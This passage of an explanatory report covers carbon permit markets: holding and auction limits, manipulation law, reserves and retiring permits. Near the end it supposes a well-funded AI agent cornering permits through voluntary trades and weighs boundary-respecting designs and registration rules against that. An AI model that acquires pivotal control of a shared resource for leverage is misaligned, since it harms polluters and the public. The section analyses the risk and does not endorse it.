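If funds sell because they correctly expect a looser cap, the price should stay low after they finish. If they sell because other funds are selling, or because they need cash, the price should recover without any new information. The rebound in February 2026 looks a little like such a recovery, but the price fell again in March, and too much news came out in between to draw a conclusion.

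A cleaner test would use permit sales made for reasons unrelated to carbon, such as when a fund loses money on gas and has to sell permits to meet a margin call. If the permit price drops and then recovers over the following weeks, the sale moved the price. Researchers could use the size of the drop to estimate how much the funds' purchases had raised the price in the autumn of 2025.

To tell whether speculators distort the price of carbon permits, researchers would need to know what each trader did from day to day. ESMA notes that funds' positions tend to follow the price, but the funds may be chasing rising prices or responding to the same news as everyone else. The exact order of trades would help to show which. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Assessing the influence of financial actors in the EU ETS* seeks to separate speculation from hedging using published reports on traders' positions,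 but these reports group traders into broad categories.

Repeated mistakes would also be informative. The rally at the end of 2025 was the third in three years, and the price fell steeply in the first months of both 2025 and 2026. If this continued, well-informed traders should start selling in December, which would shrink both the rally and the fall. But two falls are too few to establish a pattern, and the first came when American tariff announcements were also hitting other markets.

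## What rules limit how many permits one buyer may hold or trade?

Cludius and colleagues thought the EU should consider position limits if long-term holders ever threatened to squeeze its market. With such limits, the regulator doesn't need to find out why a fund is buying, because nobody may own enough permits to do much harm. The alternative is to let people buy as much as they like and punish those who manipulate the price. This doesn't restrict honest traders, but manipulation has to be proved, usually after the damage is done.

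A holding limit restricts how many permits one entity or group may own. A purchase limit restricts the share of a single auction it may buy, and a position limit restricts how many futures and options it may hold. Carbon markets use very different combinations of these limits. The table includes the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States.

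| Market | Largest share of one auction | Permits one buyer may own |
|---|---|---|
| California | 25% for polluters, 4% for investors | Limited by a formula |
| Washington State | 10% for polluters and 4% for investors under the original 2021 law | Limited by the same formula |
| RGGI | 25% | No limit |
| EU | No standing limit | No limit |

### California's holding limit

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the state's carbon market, tightened the cap and the trading rules this year. The new rules took effect on 1 September, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026).

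The holding limit depends on the year's budget, the number of permits California issues for that year. If the budget is *A*, the limit is

*H = 0.1 × 25,000,000 + 0.025 × (A − 25,000,000)*

The Washington State Legislature publishes the same formula for its own market. An entity may own 10% of the first 25 million permits and 2.5% of the rest. Trinity Consultants' *California Extends the AB 32 Cap-and-Invest Program Through 2045* gives California's 2032 budget as 136.8 million permits. For that budget, the limit is 2.5 million plus 2.795 million, or about 5.3 million permits.

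| Year | Budget (millions) | Holding limit (millions) | Limit as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 254.0 | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| 2032 | 136.8 | 5.3 | 3.9% |
| 2045 | 30.3 | 2.6 | 8.7% |

These figures use only California's budgets. Including Québec, which shares a market with California, would raise each limit by 2.5% of Québec's budget.

The limit falls more slowly than the budget, so the share of the budget that one holder may own nearly triples by 2045. The formula also allows a larger share in smaller markets. Washington issues roughly 50 million permits a year, which gives a limit of about 3.1 million, or more than 6%.

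CARB's *Facts About Holding Limit for Linked Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2024) explains that the holding limit applies separately to current and future vintages. "Current" includes permits left over from earlier years, so an investor can't avoid the limit by buying old ones. When a new year begins, that year's vintage becomes current, and an investor who has reached both limits has to sell some permits.

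Polluters get an exemption because the limit would otherwise stop the largest ones from complying. A refinery that emits 10 million tonnes a year could not hold even one year's permits under the 2026 limit of 8.2 million. It may keep the permits it needs in a compliance account, where they don't count towards the limit, and own up to 8.2 million more. It can't resell permits from the compliance account, so it can't use the exemption to stockpile permits for sale.

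But because of this exemption, the holding limit does not prevent the squeeze that Borenstein and colleagues described, in which a polluter withholds permits by locking them in this kind of account. The firm's own emissions do restrict how much it can lock away.

An investor has no such exemption and would find it hard to squeeze the market alone. CARB counted about 379 million banked permits at the end of 2024, according to slides by Cullenward (2026). Owning them all would take 47 holders, each at the 2026 limit.

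However, dozens of holders may be near the limit. The limit falls with the budget, so these holders have to sell permits or, if they are polluters, move them into their compliance accounts. A commenter quoted in CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* cites a staff estimate that this will release about 22 million permits a year from 2027 to 2030, up from 14 million under the old budgets. According to ICAP, the cap will fall by 11% a year over that period, which lowers each holding limit by about 0.6 million permits a year. Dividing 22 million by 0.6 million gives about 37 holders. This is a rough inference, but it explains why CARB cares whether apparently separate investors act together.

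### Purchase limits

A large bidder can hold down an auction price by bidding less than the permits are worth to it, or it can buy enough permits to squeeze the market later. Purchase limits mainly target the second problem. In California's auctions from 2012 to 2014, a polluter could buy up to 15% of the permits on offer, an electricity distributor 40% and any other buyer 4%, according to *Auction purchase limit definition*. The limit for polluters has since risen to 25%, but the limit for investors is still 4%.

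In California, at least 25 investors would have to bid their maximum to buy a whole auction, while four bidders could do it in RGGI. RGGI also has no holding limit, so a firm that bought a quarter of every auction could keep all its permits and buy more from other traders.

RGGI relies instead on an independent monitor, the consultancy Potomac Economics, which reviews bids and later trades and reports separately on the permits held by polluters and by investors. Washington also has an independent monitor. A monitor can see confidential bids and may notice a growing stock of permits before a deadline, but it can only report what it finds. A rise in investors' share of permits may also be harmless, for instance if banks are buying permits to deliver to polluters.

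Purchase limits can also give middlemen the market power that regulators worry about. Suppose a power company produces 30% of a market's emissions and gets no free permits. If it may buy only 25% of the permits at each auction, it has to get the rest from other traders, including investors who bought at the same auctions. If only a few investors have permits to spare, they gain market power over the company, which could otherwise have bought directly from the regulator.

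### When California counts several buyers as one

California puts linked entities into a corporate association group, whose members share one holding limit and one purchase limit, to keep an owner from getting around the limits by opening several accounts. The traditional link is ownership, for instance when one company owns more than half of another's voting shares.

The 2026 amendments also group entities that have different owners but share a person or firm with access to their plans. The details changed between January and April, when CARB's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text and Availability of Additional Documents* (2026) set out the revised version:

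| What the entities share | Who is exempt |
|---|---|
| A person who can operate or view their permit accounts | Nobody |
| An adviser who knows their permit holdings and emissions | Polluters, if the adviser works only for polluters and has no access to the tracking system; others can apply if the adviser can neither bind a client nor decide its market position |
| A commodity pool operator, which runs a fund that trades futures, or a commodity trading adviser | Entities whose operator or adviser does not have to register with the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body |

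In 2032, six funds with different owners but the same registered operator would be limited as a group to owning 5.3 million permits and buying 4% of each auction. If they counted as separate buyers, they could together own nearly 32 million permits and buy 24% of each auction. For comparison, Borenstein and colleagues' smaller scenario involved withholding 30 million permits from California's market.

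In January, CARB's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) proposed to delay the sharing of limits for existing entities until 1 January 2030, giving them until the end of 2029 to decide how to divide their limits. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026) brought the deadline forward to 31 December 2027, so the divided limits apply from 1 January 2028. A group that forms because a new applicant joins the market gets no delay. CARB thought that a long delay might create unintended incentives and that immediate enforcement could unsettle the price.

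CARB's case is mainly preventive. It argues that someone who sees several owners' accounts could help them coordinate trades, deliberately or not, and that a fund operator has considerable influence over what its funds buy. It also says investors need closer watching than polluters as permits become scarcer. Polluters mainly want to comply cheaply, whereas investors have more varied aims and some are experts in derivatives.

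CCCA (2026), an organisation that argued the investors' case, objected that a person who can see an account doesn't necessarily control it. An auditor may look at several clients' accounts without any say over what they trade, and an account representative may only carry out the owner's orders. CCCA wanted CARB to group entities only when the same person could direct their trading. It also complained that CARB had produced no evidence of coordination. However, the California Carbon Forum's *Comment Letter on the 15-Day Amendments to the Proposed Cap-and-Invest Amendments* (2026), written for a group that includes investors, supported finishing the rules on schedule.

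CCCA is right about the evidence, since CARB's reply describes what shared advisers might do and doesn't name a case in which they did it. But CARB's worry about information has some support in theory. The two firms in Borenstein and colleagues' example didn't need an agreement, because each only had to know what the other had locked away. A person who can see both accounts could pass on that information without controlling either firm.

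The same example makes the exemption for polluters look too generous. Two large polluters may share an adviser who knows both their positions, as long as that adviser has no investor clients and cannot log in to the tracking system. CARB assumes that polluters want cheap permits, but Hintermann found that all ten of the largest European power companies stood to gain from high permit prices. The exemption makes more sense for small firms that can't afford their own specialist. Commenters had warned CARB that the January version would burden such firms with legal costs.

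Grouping also has drawbacks for the market. CCCA cites a CARB estimate that the new rules could force investors to sell 23 million permits, about 6% of the bank at the end of 2024. CARB later expected the number to be near the low end of its range. The sales would lower the price for a while, which polluters might welcome. But if some investors then left for good, polluters would have fewer firms to buy from when they ran short.

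California also prohibits buyers who can't own more permits from paying another entity to hold permits for them. A registered entity may not hold permits under an agreement that gives an outsider any control over how it trades them, with exceptions for disclosed associates and for lenders after a default. Firms that transfer permits without reporting a price must show CARB the contract, invoices and confirmation from the other party.

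These rules apply only to California's permit accounts. CCCA warned that investors might move into futures, where CARB has little authority. The CFTC's 2020 federal position limits cover 25 farm, metal and energy contracts but no carbon permits, so traders in permit futures face only the limits that exchanges set. A trader could buy a large futures position and take delivery close to the surrender deadline. The permits it received would still have to fit under its holding limit, but a large futures position can move the price before delivery.

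### How EU law defines manipulation

The EU relies mostly on conduct rules. Its Market Abuse Regulation has covered permits since 2018, including those sold at auction. Under Article 12, a trader manipulates the market if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it pushes the price to an "abnormal or artificial level". A trader can defend itself by showing it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

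Article 12 also lists examples, two of which closely fit permit markets. In the first, one trader, or several acting together, secures a dominant position over supply or demand that fixes prices or creates other unfair trading conditions, or is likely to do so. This is close to the legal description of a corner. In the second, someone trades permits or their derivatives before an auction in a way that fixes the auction price at an artificial level or misleads the bidders.

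In the earlier example of a corner, the trader held 15 of the 100 permits when polluters needed 95. The regulation gives no percentage at which a position becomes dominant, so a regulator could argue that 15% was enough because polluters needed ten of the trader's permits to cover their emissions. The trader would reply that it had bought openly, told no lies and asked a high price for something scarce. The regulator would have to persuade a court that the price was unfair, and not just high.

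The regulator would not have to prove that the trader intended to manipulate the market, because Article 12 mainly concerns the effect or likely effect of the trader's conduct. A criminal case normally does require intent. National regulators must be able to fine a company at least €15 million or 15% of its yearly turnover for manipulation.

Holding a large stock of permits is not illegal in itself. A bank that owns 50 million permits because it has promised to deliver them in December isn't manipulating the price, while a trader with far fewer might manipulate it when few permits are left on the market. A regulator needs to see a company's permits and futures together to distinguish the two cases, but gaps in the Union Registry make this difficult.

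EU law sets position limits for farm commodities and some other important commodity contracts, but not for permit derivatives, which it treats as a separate category. A 2024 reform required exchanges to apply "position management controls" to permit derivatives. An exchange can now ask a trader why it holds a position and tell it to reduce the position or sell some of it back into the market. Unlike a numerical limit, which would apply automatically, these controls require someone at the exchange to decide when to intervene.

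Banks hold far larger futures positions than speculative funds do, mostly to serve polluters, so a strict numerical limit on futures would probably constrain the banks first. The usual solution is to exempt hedging, but then the regulator has to judge which positions are hedges. A limit on futures also would not stop a rich buyer from purchasing actual permits and keeping them in its registry account.

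### What American prosecutors have to prove

American federal law prohibits manipulating the price of a commodity in interstate commerce, cornering it, or attempting either. The CFTC enforces this alongside the Department of Justice. In a traditional manipulation case, it has to prove four things:

1. The trader was able to influence the price.
2. The price was artificial, meaning that it did not reflect the ordinary forces of supply and demand.
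3. The trader caused the artificial price.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

The second and third points are especially hard to prove for permits. An expert for the CFTC would have to estimate what permits would otherwise have cost, which depends on abatement costs, future caps and the weather. In RECLAIM, any company accused of raising the permit price could have pointed in its defence to the real shortage and the electricity crisis. The premiums that Kolstad and Wolak found would be weak evidence, because late buying might explain them.

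Attempted manipulation is easier to prove, because the CFTC needs to show only that the trader intended to manipulate the price and took some step towards doing so. It doesn't have to show that the price became artificial or that the trader made money, so BP's loss on its propane squeeze in February 2004 was no defence.

BP's recorded phone calls didn't lead to convictions of the traders charged over the squeeze. A federal judge dismissed the criminal case against four of them in 2009. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011 because the law at the time of the trades exempted many private deals between large companies. Congress had already removed that exemption in its 2010 financial reform, which matters for permit markets because they depend heavily on private deals.

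The 2010 reform also gave the CFTC broader powers against fraud. Under Rule 180.1, it can act against a trader who intentionally or recklessly deceives the market, without proving that the price was artificial. The rule would cover a trader who spreads false rumours of a permit shortage or posts bids it plans to cancel. It is much less useful against a trader who quietly buys a large stock of permits without deceiving anyone.

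A trader that moves a price for its own benefit can still defeat a manipulation case in court. In 2018 a federal judge rejected the CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW, whose bids had affected the settlement price of an interest-rate contract it profited from. DRW argued that its bids were genuine and that the contract was worth more than other traders thought. The judge found that the CFTC had not shown that the price was artificial. A permit holder who sincerely expects a tighter cap could make the same argument.

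CCCA thought that federal law made California's new grouping rules for fund operators unnecessary. CARB answered that permits differ from other commodities because the state created them so that polluters could comply, and that it is responsible for trade in the permits themselves. CARB's position is stronger on the practical point, because a federal case can take years and a polluter that has to surrender permits in November can't wait that long.

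### Price ceilings and reserves

A regulator can also make a squeeze less profitable by selling more permits when the price gets too high. Unlike a holding limit, this works against any number of holders. It also works when nobody has broken a rule and the price has risen because of an ordinary shortage.

California has two reserves and a price ceiling. According to a comment in CARB's summary, a permit currently costs about $65 from the first reserve, $84 from the second and $103 at the ceiling. The first reserve contains 66.8 million permits and the second 89.5 million. CARB plans to add about 13.7 million to the first from the budgets after 2030. Under the state law published by Counsel Stack, permits that remain unsold at auction for more than two years also go into the reserves, so permits left over when demand is weak add to the supply available in a later shortage.

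If the market has no surplus and polluters can buy from the reserves in time, a group of holders would have to withhold more than 66.8 million permits to push the price much above $65, and more than 156.3 million to push it much above $84. At the 2026 holding limit, the first would take nine investors and the second would take 20. Any surplus would increase the number of permits they have to withhold.

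Below $65, the reserves offer much less help. If permits cost $35, a trader who creates a shortage can nearly double its money before polluters would want to buy from the first reserve. CARB used to offer a reserve sale whenever the previous quarter's auction cleared at 60% or more of the first reserve price, which is $39 at current prices. The 2026 rules raise the threshold to 80%, or $52. Business groups objected that help would now come later, but reserve permits still cost $65 whenever CARB offers them, so the change matters less than it first appears.

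CARB also offers a sale every year shortly before the 1 November surrender deadline, whatever the auction price. This helps against a late squeeze, which a trigger based on the previous quarter might miss. CARB had offered five other sales in response to high auction prices by April 2026, but none took place because no qualified buyers applied, and nobody knows how well the reserves would work in an emergency.

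Once the reserves are empty, polluters can buy permits at the price ceiling. Under the September 2024 rules, as published by Justia, only covered firms that are short of permits can do this, and they can buy only what they need for the next deadline, so a speculator can't buy up the extra supply. These sales have no fixed maximum, so a polluter never has to pay much more than the ceiling price to a trader who has cornered the market.

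This protection can let total emissions exceed the cap. Until last year, California had to spend the money from ceiling sales on cutting emissions elsewhere by at least as much as those sales allowed. A 2025 law instead sends the money to a state fund, and the legislature will decide how to spend it. If a shortage, real or contrived, now pushed the price to the ceiling, there would be no guarantee that equal cuts elsewhere would offset the extra emissions.

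California has another pool of 118.3 million permits, which CARB removed from the budgets for 2027 to 2030. CARB will give them to manufacturers that invest in cleaner production between 2028 and 2035. These permits would do little to stop a squeeze, because a high price does not trigger their release.

A reserve with a fixed size can run out, and then it can no longer hold the price down. RGGI releases extra permits from a reserve when an auction reaches a set price. In March 2024, bidders bought that year's entire reserve at $16 a permit, and by September the auction price had reached $25.75.

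The EU has no price ceiling, and its Market Stability Reserve responds mainly to the size of the surplus. Under the rules as amended in 2023, it works as follows:

| Surplus permits in the market | What the reserve does |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Takes in a number equal to 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Takes in the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
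| Below 400 million | Releases 100 million |

The reserve takes permits from future auctions, so nobody loses permits they already own. The surplus was 1.02 billion permits in 2025, so the rule removes about 187 million.

The reserve counts all surplus permits, regardless of who owns them or whether they are for sale, so it can worsen a shortage caused by hoarding. Suppose a trader keeps 50 million permits off the market and polluters respond by emitting 50 million tonnes less, which leaves the surplus 50 million larger than it would have been. If the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve withdraws another 50 million permits from the auctions, and polluters face twice the shortage the trader created.

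The opposite problem arises when permits run low. If the surplus falls to 450 million and one holder owns 350 million of it, everyone else has only 100 million to share. The reserve still releases nothing, because the total surplus is above the 400 million threshold.

A separate rule releases 75 million permits if the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average of the previous two years. If permits had averaged €74 over those years, they would have to average almost €178 for six months to trigger the release. A squeeze in the weeks before the September deadline could be very profitable and end long before the rule took effect. The rule is better suited to a lasting shortage, and it avoids flooding the market whenever the price jumps for a few weeks.

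## Can someone who does not pollute buy permits and keep them unused?

Many permit markets let anyone buy permits, and buyers do not have to use or resell them. Since the early days of the American sulphur dioxide market, environmental groups have bought permits and retired them so that no power plant can ever use them.

A bidder that owned no power plant only had to open a general account and send in a bid with payment, according to EPA's *Annual Auction*. Outsiders could also buy through a broker, or pay an environmental group to retire permits for them.

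### Who has retired permits, and how many

The head of one non-profit group told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he wanted such groups to hold 10% of all sulphur permits. His group had bought one for $350. In 1995, students from seven law schools bought permits at the Chicago Board of Trade. American City & County's *College Students Fund Air Pollution Cut* reports that fifty economics students at Bates College in Maine put in $5 each to bid for a single permit.

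Some retired permits came as gifts or through lawsuits. The Adirondack Council, an environmental group in New York State, received 1,925 permits from a co-owner of an Ohio coal plant that had broken the Clean Air Act, according to North Country Now.

EPA's *Acid Rain Allowances* says that individuals and environmental groups retired about 36,000 permits in 1995, including donated ones, or 0.4% of the 8.7 million issued that year. *Two-Sided Emissions Allowance Markets and the Self-Correction Criterion* (Smith 2004) cites a press release by the Acid Rain Retirement Fund that gives a cumulative total of 7,829 by 2003, so the two figures must count different things. Both are very small compared with the millions of permits that power companies had banked.

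They were even smaller at the official auctions. The table draws on EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2006) and its counterparts for 2010, 2025 and 2026. Each auction offered 250,000 permits, half usable immediately and half usable seven years later.

| Auction | Clearing price of permits usable at once | Permits that student and environmental groups bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $860.07 | 17 |
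| 2010 | $36.20 | 41 |
| 2025 | $0.01 | Unknown: one buyer, listed as "J. M.", took all 250,000 |
| 2026 | No bids | 0 |

Ferrari, Mekni and colleagues (2010) point out in *Du bien-fondé de la participation des citoyens aux marchés de permis d'émissions* ("On the legitimacy of citizen participation in permit markets") that EU law also allows citizens to buy permits and withdraw them. The thesis *Citizens participation in tradable emissions permits market* describes emerging demand for this from citizens and environmental groups. But the EU market is so large that retiring 1% of the permits auctioned in 2025 would have cost about €436 million at that year's average price of €74.

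### When retirement lowers emissions

In the example from the first section, two polluters would emit 20 units without a cap, the cap is 10, and the permit price is 5. If an outsider buys one permit and retires it, the polluters can emit only 9 units, and the price rises to 5.5. If the cap were 25, the polluters would leave five permits unused anyway, so an outsider could buy all five without changing emissions.

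Keeping a permit unused reduces emissions only if someone else would eventually have used it. Power companies left 3.4 million sulphur permits unused in 1995, but they were saving most of them for the tighter cap after 2000, so a permit retired in 1995 still prevented a ton of emissions later. By 2025 a permit cost one cent, and J. M. spent $2,500 on permits to emit 250,000 tons. If the plan was to retire them, the purchase almost certainly prevented no emissions.

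Carbon permits still sell for substantial prices, so some people now recommend buying and retiring them. In *Buy and Retire Polluters' Rights to Emit CO2*, del Villar (2025) argues that permits in well-designed markets cost $20 to $85 a tonne, while EPA puts the harm from a tonne at about $230. This comparison holds only if retiring one permit prevents one tonne of emissions. In the EU, a retired permit may prevent much less or much more than a tonne, depending on when its owner cancels it.

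### Do outsiders' purchases reveal what clean air is worth?

Smith argues that retirement can correct a regulator's mistake. Suppose that in the example the harm to the public from each unit of emissions rises steadily, from 1 for the first unit to 10 for the tenth. Polluters will pay only 5 for the permit that covers the tenth unit, so the public should outbid them. If people bid the full harm, they would buy 3.33 permits. Emissions would fall to 6.67, where one more unit would do harm of 6.67 and save the polluters 6.67.

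Buying permits and keeping them unused can only correct a cap that is too loose. If the regulator had issued just 5 permits, the price would be 7.5 and the harm from the last unit would be 5, so the public would buy nothing and the cap would remain too tight.

Even when the cap is too loose, people have a reason to let others buy the permits. If a thousand people share the harm equally, the tenth unit of pollution harms each of them by only 0.01, and nobody will pay 5 for a permit to prevent that. Ferrari and colleagues show that in theory each person buys permits only until their own share of the harm equals the price. If some people suffer more than others, only the one who suffers most buys any.

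In practice people are less selfish than this. Laboratory subjects give more to common causes than the theory predicts, and the Bates students did buy their permit. Smith and her co-author Andrew Yates therefore assume that the public's bids reflect some fraction of the true harm. In the example, the public buys permits only if that fraction exceeds one half. At 80%, it buys 2.31 permits instead of 3.33.

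A retired permit shows that somebody cared enough to pay for it, but the total retired is a poor measure of what clean air is worth. Free-riding makes the total too low, and other motives can raise it. In 2006 the Clean Air Conservancy bid $1,700 for each of its two permits, almost twice the clearing price, and had to pay what it bid. It may have bid that much only to be sure of winning.

Economists disagree about whether these purchases can do harm. The thesis on citizen participation finds that they never do if the cap is too loose. According to *Citizen's participation in permit markets and social welfare under uncertainty* (2013), however, this result depends on citizens being risk-neutral and having rational expectations. People who overestimate the harm from pollution might retire permits that were worth more to polluters than the damage prevented.

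A regulator that expects non-polluters to buy permits may also change the cap. *Optimal pollution permit endowments in markets with endogenous emissions* (Smith and Yates, 2003) found that a regulator unsure how much harm pollution does should issue more permits in the first period if it can learn from citizens' purchases. Citizens stay out of the market when the cap is tight, so the regulator learns that they want cleaner air only if the cap is loose enough for them to buy. It can then tighten the cap later.

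Herweg and Schmidt (2022) are more pessimistic in *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-Conscious Consumers*. In their model, politics keeps the carbon price below the efficient level, and the option to buy and delete permits raises emissions and lowers welfare. By contrast, an earlier paper by Malueg and Yates found that the mere presence of citizens in the market gives industry less reason to lobby for too many permits, according to the World Bank's *Permits and participation*. These results are all theoretical, and outsiders have bought so few permits that no regulator has yet had much reason to take the findings into account.

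### Buy, bank, burn

In the EU, retiring a permit at once can be nearly useless, because the Market Stability Reserve responds to the surplus. A cancelled permit no longer counts towards the surplus, so the reserve withdraws fewer permits from future auctions. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2019), in *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program*, found a way to turn this rule to an environmentalist's advantage:

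1. An outsider buys a permit and keeps it. Polluters know that they will eventually have one fewer, so the price rises and they emit less now.
2. Like any hoarded permit, the outsider's still counts as surplus, so the reserve withdraws more permits from the auctions.
3. The regulator destroys the permits in the reserve above a certain threshold, so some of the withdrawn permits never return.
4. Once the surplus falls below 833 million, the reserve stops withdrawing permits. The outsider then cancels its own permit, and the reserve no longer makes up for it.

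They estimated the effect with a model of two periods. Polluters can save permits from the first period for the second, and for each permit saved, the regulator removes 0.8 of a permit from the second period's supply. With no interest, the model gives these results for one permit:

| | Cancelled at once | Held, then cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the surplus after the first period | −0.83 | +0.83 |
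| Change in the permits the regulator removes | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Permits the outsider cancels | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in total emissions | 0.33 | 1.67 |

With the first method, polluters make up for most of the missing permit by saving fewer permits, and the regulator then removes fewer. With the second, the regulator cancels another two-thirds of a permit on top of the one the outsider cancels. At €74 a permit, preventing a tonne costs about €222 with the first method and €44 with the second. The second method is also cheaper in a version of the model with many periods.

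Under the same rule, climate measures announced far in advance can raise total emissions, as *An Endogenous Emission Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2020) shows. If a government says now that it will close its coal plants in ten years, polluters expect permits to be cheap by then. They save fewer permits and emit more today, so the surplus shrinks and the regulator destroys fewer permits. Gerlagh and Heijmans took the problem to the Dutch emissions authority and the EU and recommended dealing with it in the next reform, according to *Manipulation of the carbon emissions system threatens climate targets* (2019).

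### Does it still work?

The rules have changed since 2019, and the first change made holding permits before cancelling them more effective. At the 2025 surplus, each extra surplus permit now reduces the number auctioned by one. If the regulator destroyed every permit it withdrew, Gerlagh and Heijmans's formulas would give no reduction in emissions for a permit cancelled immediately, and a reduction of two tonnes for a permit held first. If the reserve instead kept the withdrawn permits and sold them later, either method would prevent one tonne of emissions per permit.

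Which case applies depends on how full the reserve is. Until now the regulator has destroyed any permits the reserve held above 400 million, more than 3 billion since 2023. On 20 October 2026 the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to raise this threshold to 700 million (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). A reserve that starts at 400 million could then take in another 300 million before the regulator destroys any, which would take about a year and a half at the current intake of 187 million a year. If the reserve never exceeds the threshold, the permits that entered it because an outsider held others unused are not destroyed and can return to the market in a shortage.

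The strategy may also not work for much longer. If nothing else changed, one round of withdrawals would bring the surplus down to 833 million permits, and after that, holding a permit would trigger no further withdrawals. The strategy still works in theory in the autumn of 2026, but its advantage over simple cancellation will probably shrink once the new threshold takes effect. That advantage could change again, because the Commission proposed a wider reform of the reserve in July.

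### Retirement or withholding?

An outsider who follows Gerlagh and Heijmans's advice looks exactly like a speculator, since both buy permits and hold them while the price rises. Cancelling the permits immediately would prove good intentions, but the EU's rules give a sincere environmentalist a reason to wait.

In the American sulphur market, a buyer could retire permits just by promising to keep them unused. The permits never expire, so the Adirondack Council agreed to hold its 1,925 in trust forever and never sell them or give them away. If it had broken that agreement, a power plant could have used them.

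An outsider that breaks its promise to cancel a permit could lose money. Suppose that in the two-period model everyone expects the outsider to cancel its permit, but it sells in the second period instead. It bought at a price raised by the expected cancellation, and it sells to polluters who saved extra permits because they expected a shortage. The second-period price is slightly lower than if the outsider had never bought, so it loses money. Total emissions are still 0.67 tonnes lower, because the regulator doesn't bring back the permits it removed.

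A dishonest holder would do better to buy permits quietly, announce that they will be retired, and sell them as soon as the price jumps. EU law would probably treat this as a misleading signal. It would be much harder to punish a holder who honestly changed their mind several years later.

### How a government can answer a large purchase

A rich outsider might try to tighten the cap by buying a large share of the permits. In the running example, buying three of the ten would cut emissions to 7 and raise the price to 6.5. But the regulator could undo the effect by issuing three more, which would return emissions to 10 and the price to 5.

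The EU's new threshold lets the reserve keep up to 300 million more permits than before. An outsider would have to spend about €22 billion to take that many off the market at €74 each, and more if its purchases drove up the price. Kefeli reports that the Council wants the larger reserve as a buffer against shortages, particularly after the mid-2030s.

The number came out of political bargaining. The Commission wanted to suspend the destruction of permits indefinitely. The Council wanted to suspend it until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). Parliament voted for 650 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*. Each institution could propose changing the future supply by hundreds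 of millions of permits without buying any.

Governments are also willing to add permits because of the price alone. In the EU's second carbon market, for heating and road fuel, negotiators agreed to double the number of permits that the reserve can release when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 money. The new figure is 40 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*. The market has not fully started yet, so they agreed to this before any such price rise had happened.

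But new rules take time. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* links the threshold proposal to EU leaders' concerns in March about energy prices. The provisional deal came seven months later, which would be too late to stop a short squeeze.

Traders in RGGI, the north-eastern American market, bet on such a delay in 2026. According to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026), they assumed the states could do little to bring prices down that year. The price was about $45 before the June auction, fell to $39.35 when the auction cleared at $35, and was back at about $45 by the end of the month. RGGI's administrators had said there were enough permits for that year's compliance. Xpansiv runs a marketplace for permits, so its account of what traders believed calls for some caution.

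A government can also leave the cap alone and regulate polluters directly. An American power plant that owns sulphur permits must still obey other federal and state limits, and if those are stricter than the cap, the permits lose their value whoever owns them. Later rules of this kind probably explain much of why sulphur permits became almost worthless. In the 2006 auction, buyers paid $110 million for 125,000 permits that could be used immediately. At the clearing price in EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2011), the same number cost $250,000.

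## Could a well-funded AI agent legally buy control of a capped commons?

An AI agent can't own permits, but a company can own them and let an AI agent decide what to buy. In California, such a company would soon reach the holding limit. The EU has no holding limit, so the main obstacles there are the cost of the permits, the law against manipulation and the government's power to issue more permits.

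### Why respecting property may not be enough

In a 2022 series of essays called *«Boundaries»*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch developed an idea in AI safety, which is to build agents that respect boundaries. In his sense, a boundary separates a living system from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell or a fence for a household. An agent that respects a person's boundaries may offer them a trade but may not break into their house or tamper with their mind. Its designers wouldn't have to teach it everything people value, because it would mostly leave people to look after those things themselves.

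A commons is awkward for this idea, because nobody has a fence around the air. Permits seem to help, since they give each unit of the resource an owner whose consent the agent needs. But they also make it possible to acquire the whole resource through voluntary trades. (This is an inference about permit markets, not a point taken from Critch.)

In the earlier example of a corner, a trader bought 15 permits from willing sellers at 20 each and then charged other polluters 100. An agent that checked only whether each seller had agreed would find nothing wrong. The polluters who lost money took no part in those purchases, and nobody took or damaged their property. They lost money because they couldn't cover their emissions without the trader's permits.

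An agent can't avoid every effect on prices, because even buying bread makes it very slightly more expensive for everyone else. A more workable rule would bar the agent from becoming a pivotal holder, meaning one that owns more permits than the market's surplus. Even this rule would fail if several agents each held less than the surplus but together held more.

### Who can own a permit

Under the EU's emissions trading directive, any person may hold allowances, and "person" means a human being or a legal entity such as a company. Software is neither, so it can't hold them. American law doesn't generally recognise AI systems as legal persons either, so an AI system can't own property there.

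California's registration rules would stop an AI system from opening an account in its own name. CARB lets individuals with no emissions to cover buy permits if they live in the United States. They must supply a date of birth, a home address, a recent bank statement and a government-issued photo ID, and a notary has to certify one of the documents. CARB turns away anyone with a felony conviction in the previous five years.

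A company can register, but it must tell CARB who its directors and officers are, who can make binding decisions for it, and who controls more than 10% of its votes. If it has no emissions to cover, it must also submit its founding documents and loan agreements, describe its planned trading, and state where its money comes from and how much it expects to put into the carbon market.

From 2028 such a company must always employ someone in the United States with authority to bind it legally. It will also need at least two account representatives who live there. CARB expected the two-representative rule to affect only about ten accounts, less than 2% of registered non-polluters.

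These rules ensure that CARB can find a person behind every account, but they don't require that person to choose the trades. A company could follow an AI system's advice on every purchase and still comply.

### Who answers for the agent's trades

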